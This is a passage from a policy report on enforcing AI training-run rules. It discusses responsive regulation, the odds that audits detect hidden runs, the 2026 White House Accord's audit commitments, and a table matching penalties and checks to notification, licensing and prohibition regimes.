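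These objections carry more weight when the rule guards against a smaller danger. It would be hard to justify reading a company's internal messages for years to check that it had filed every required notification. The same intrusion might be reasonable if it prevented a run with a substantial chance of killing many people. Even then, the company could ask for a court to review inspectors' demands, and for the powers to expire unless legislators renew them.

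### Scrutiny that rises with suspicion

One way to limit the intrusion is to start gently and become stricter only with developers that give cause for concern. The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with most cases handled at the bottom by persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, fines and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking its licence, and it moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that harsh treatment can make willing companies resentful, and that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can impose much harsher penalties.

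For AI developers, the lowest step could be a declaration that officials compare with cloud and chip-sale records. An unexplained gap would start the staged response that Baker and colleagues propose for false alarms. If the developer refused to cooperate, the regulator could place it under continuous monitoring or cut off its chip supply.

When the IAEA plans inspections, it similarly considers how complete and punctual a state's reports are and how readily the state admits inspectors. However, it works out the possible routes to a bomb without judging whether the state intends to build one, so it examines friendly governments too.

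That safeguard matters because a skilled violator may look exactly like an honest company. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 developers and can afford six audits a year, each with a 90% chance of finding a hidden run. If it picks developers at random, audits catch 27% of hidden runs. Including the 10% chance of detection by other routes, the total chance is 34%, just enough to deter developers from evading the licensing rule.

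If the regulator instead uses five of its six audits on the five developers it suspects, only one is left for the other 15. An unsuspected developer's chance of being detected falls to 15%, which makes hiding a run profitable. The regulator would need ten audits a year to audit all five suspects and still deter the rest. It should therefore keep a minimum number of random audits and add further audits for developers it suspects.

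Gradual escalation is also too slow if a dangerous run may still be under way. For a prohibited run, the first step would have to be an immediate inspection, with the power to pause the work while the developer explains itself.

### What current audit measures test

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is one page long and not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". Under its terms, the companies are to press ahead and police themselves, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

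The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text at length. The monitoring covers models "during training and deployment", so it should include unreleased models.

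The outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could do this for every model a company disclosed without learning of any it hadn't disclosed. The quoted commitments don't mention declaring training runs or accounting for compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so audits could vary widely in depth between companies. A brief review of one system would be about AAL-1, and a company that opened its records and staff to auditors for months might reach AAL-2, but neither level tests whether the company's disclosures are complete.

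Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies rent out computing power on a very large scale, and their records could help an auditor check how much their customers used. Because the accord carries no penalty, any deterrence has to come from reputation or from other laws.

State audit measures, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor law, can be placed on the same scale by what they let an auditor see. A duty to check that a developer follows its own safety framework corresponds to AAL-1 or AAL-2. Standards for who may work as an auditor can make the findings more trustworthy, but they don't expand what auditors examine. Neither kind of rule is enough by itself to establish whether a developer has reported every training run. To check that, auditors would need a right to a full account of the computing power a company owns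 or rents, and a way to confirm it with suppliers.

### Matching enforcement to the rule

No published standard specifies which combination of penalties and checks each kind of rule needs. The matches below are a judgement based on the arithmetic above, which uses invented gains of $20 million, $200 million and $5 billion.

| Rule | Penalties | Checks | Chance of detection to aim for | Remaining risk |
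|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Fines in proportion to turnover, with leniency for honest errors and prompt corrections | Comparison with cloud and chip-sale records, protected informants, and a few random inspections | Above 3% with a $600 million fine, and about 10% to allow for late or uncertain payment | Some in-house runs stay hidden, and the regulator knows less than it should |
| Licensing | Fines of $600 million to $2 billion, personal liability, and loss of access to chips or customers | Unannounced random inspections of every large developer, with AAL-3 audits once they are feasible | At least 33% with a $600 million fine, or 10% with a $2 billion fine | Overconfident developers, companies that can't pay, and undeclared clusters |
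| Prohibition | Prison and the largest fines a court can collect, or sanctions against states, but only as a backup | Tracking of chips from the factory, continuous checks approaching AAL-4, searches for undeclared clusters, and power to halt a run at once | About 90%, before the run can do harm | Small or scattered clusters and state-backed projects, any of which could be enough for a catastrophe |
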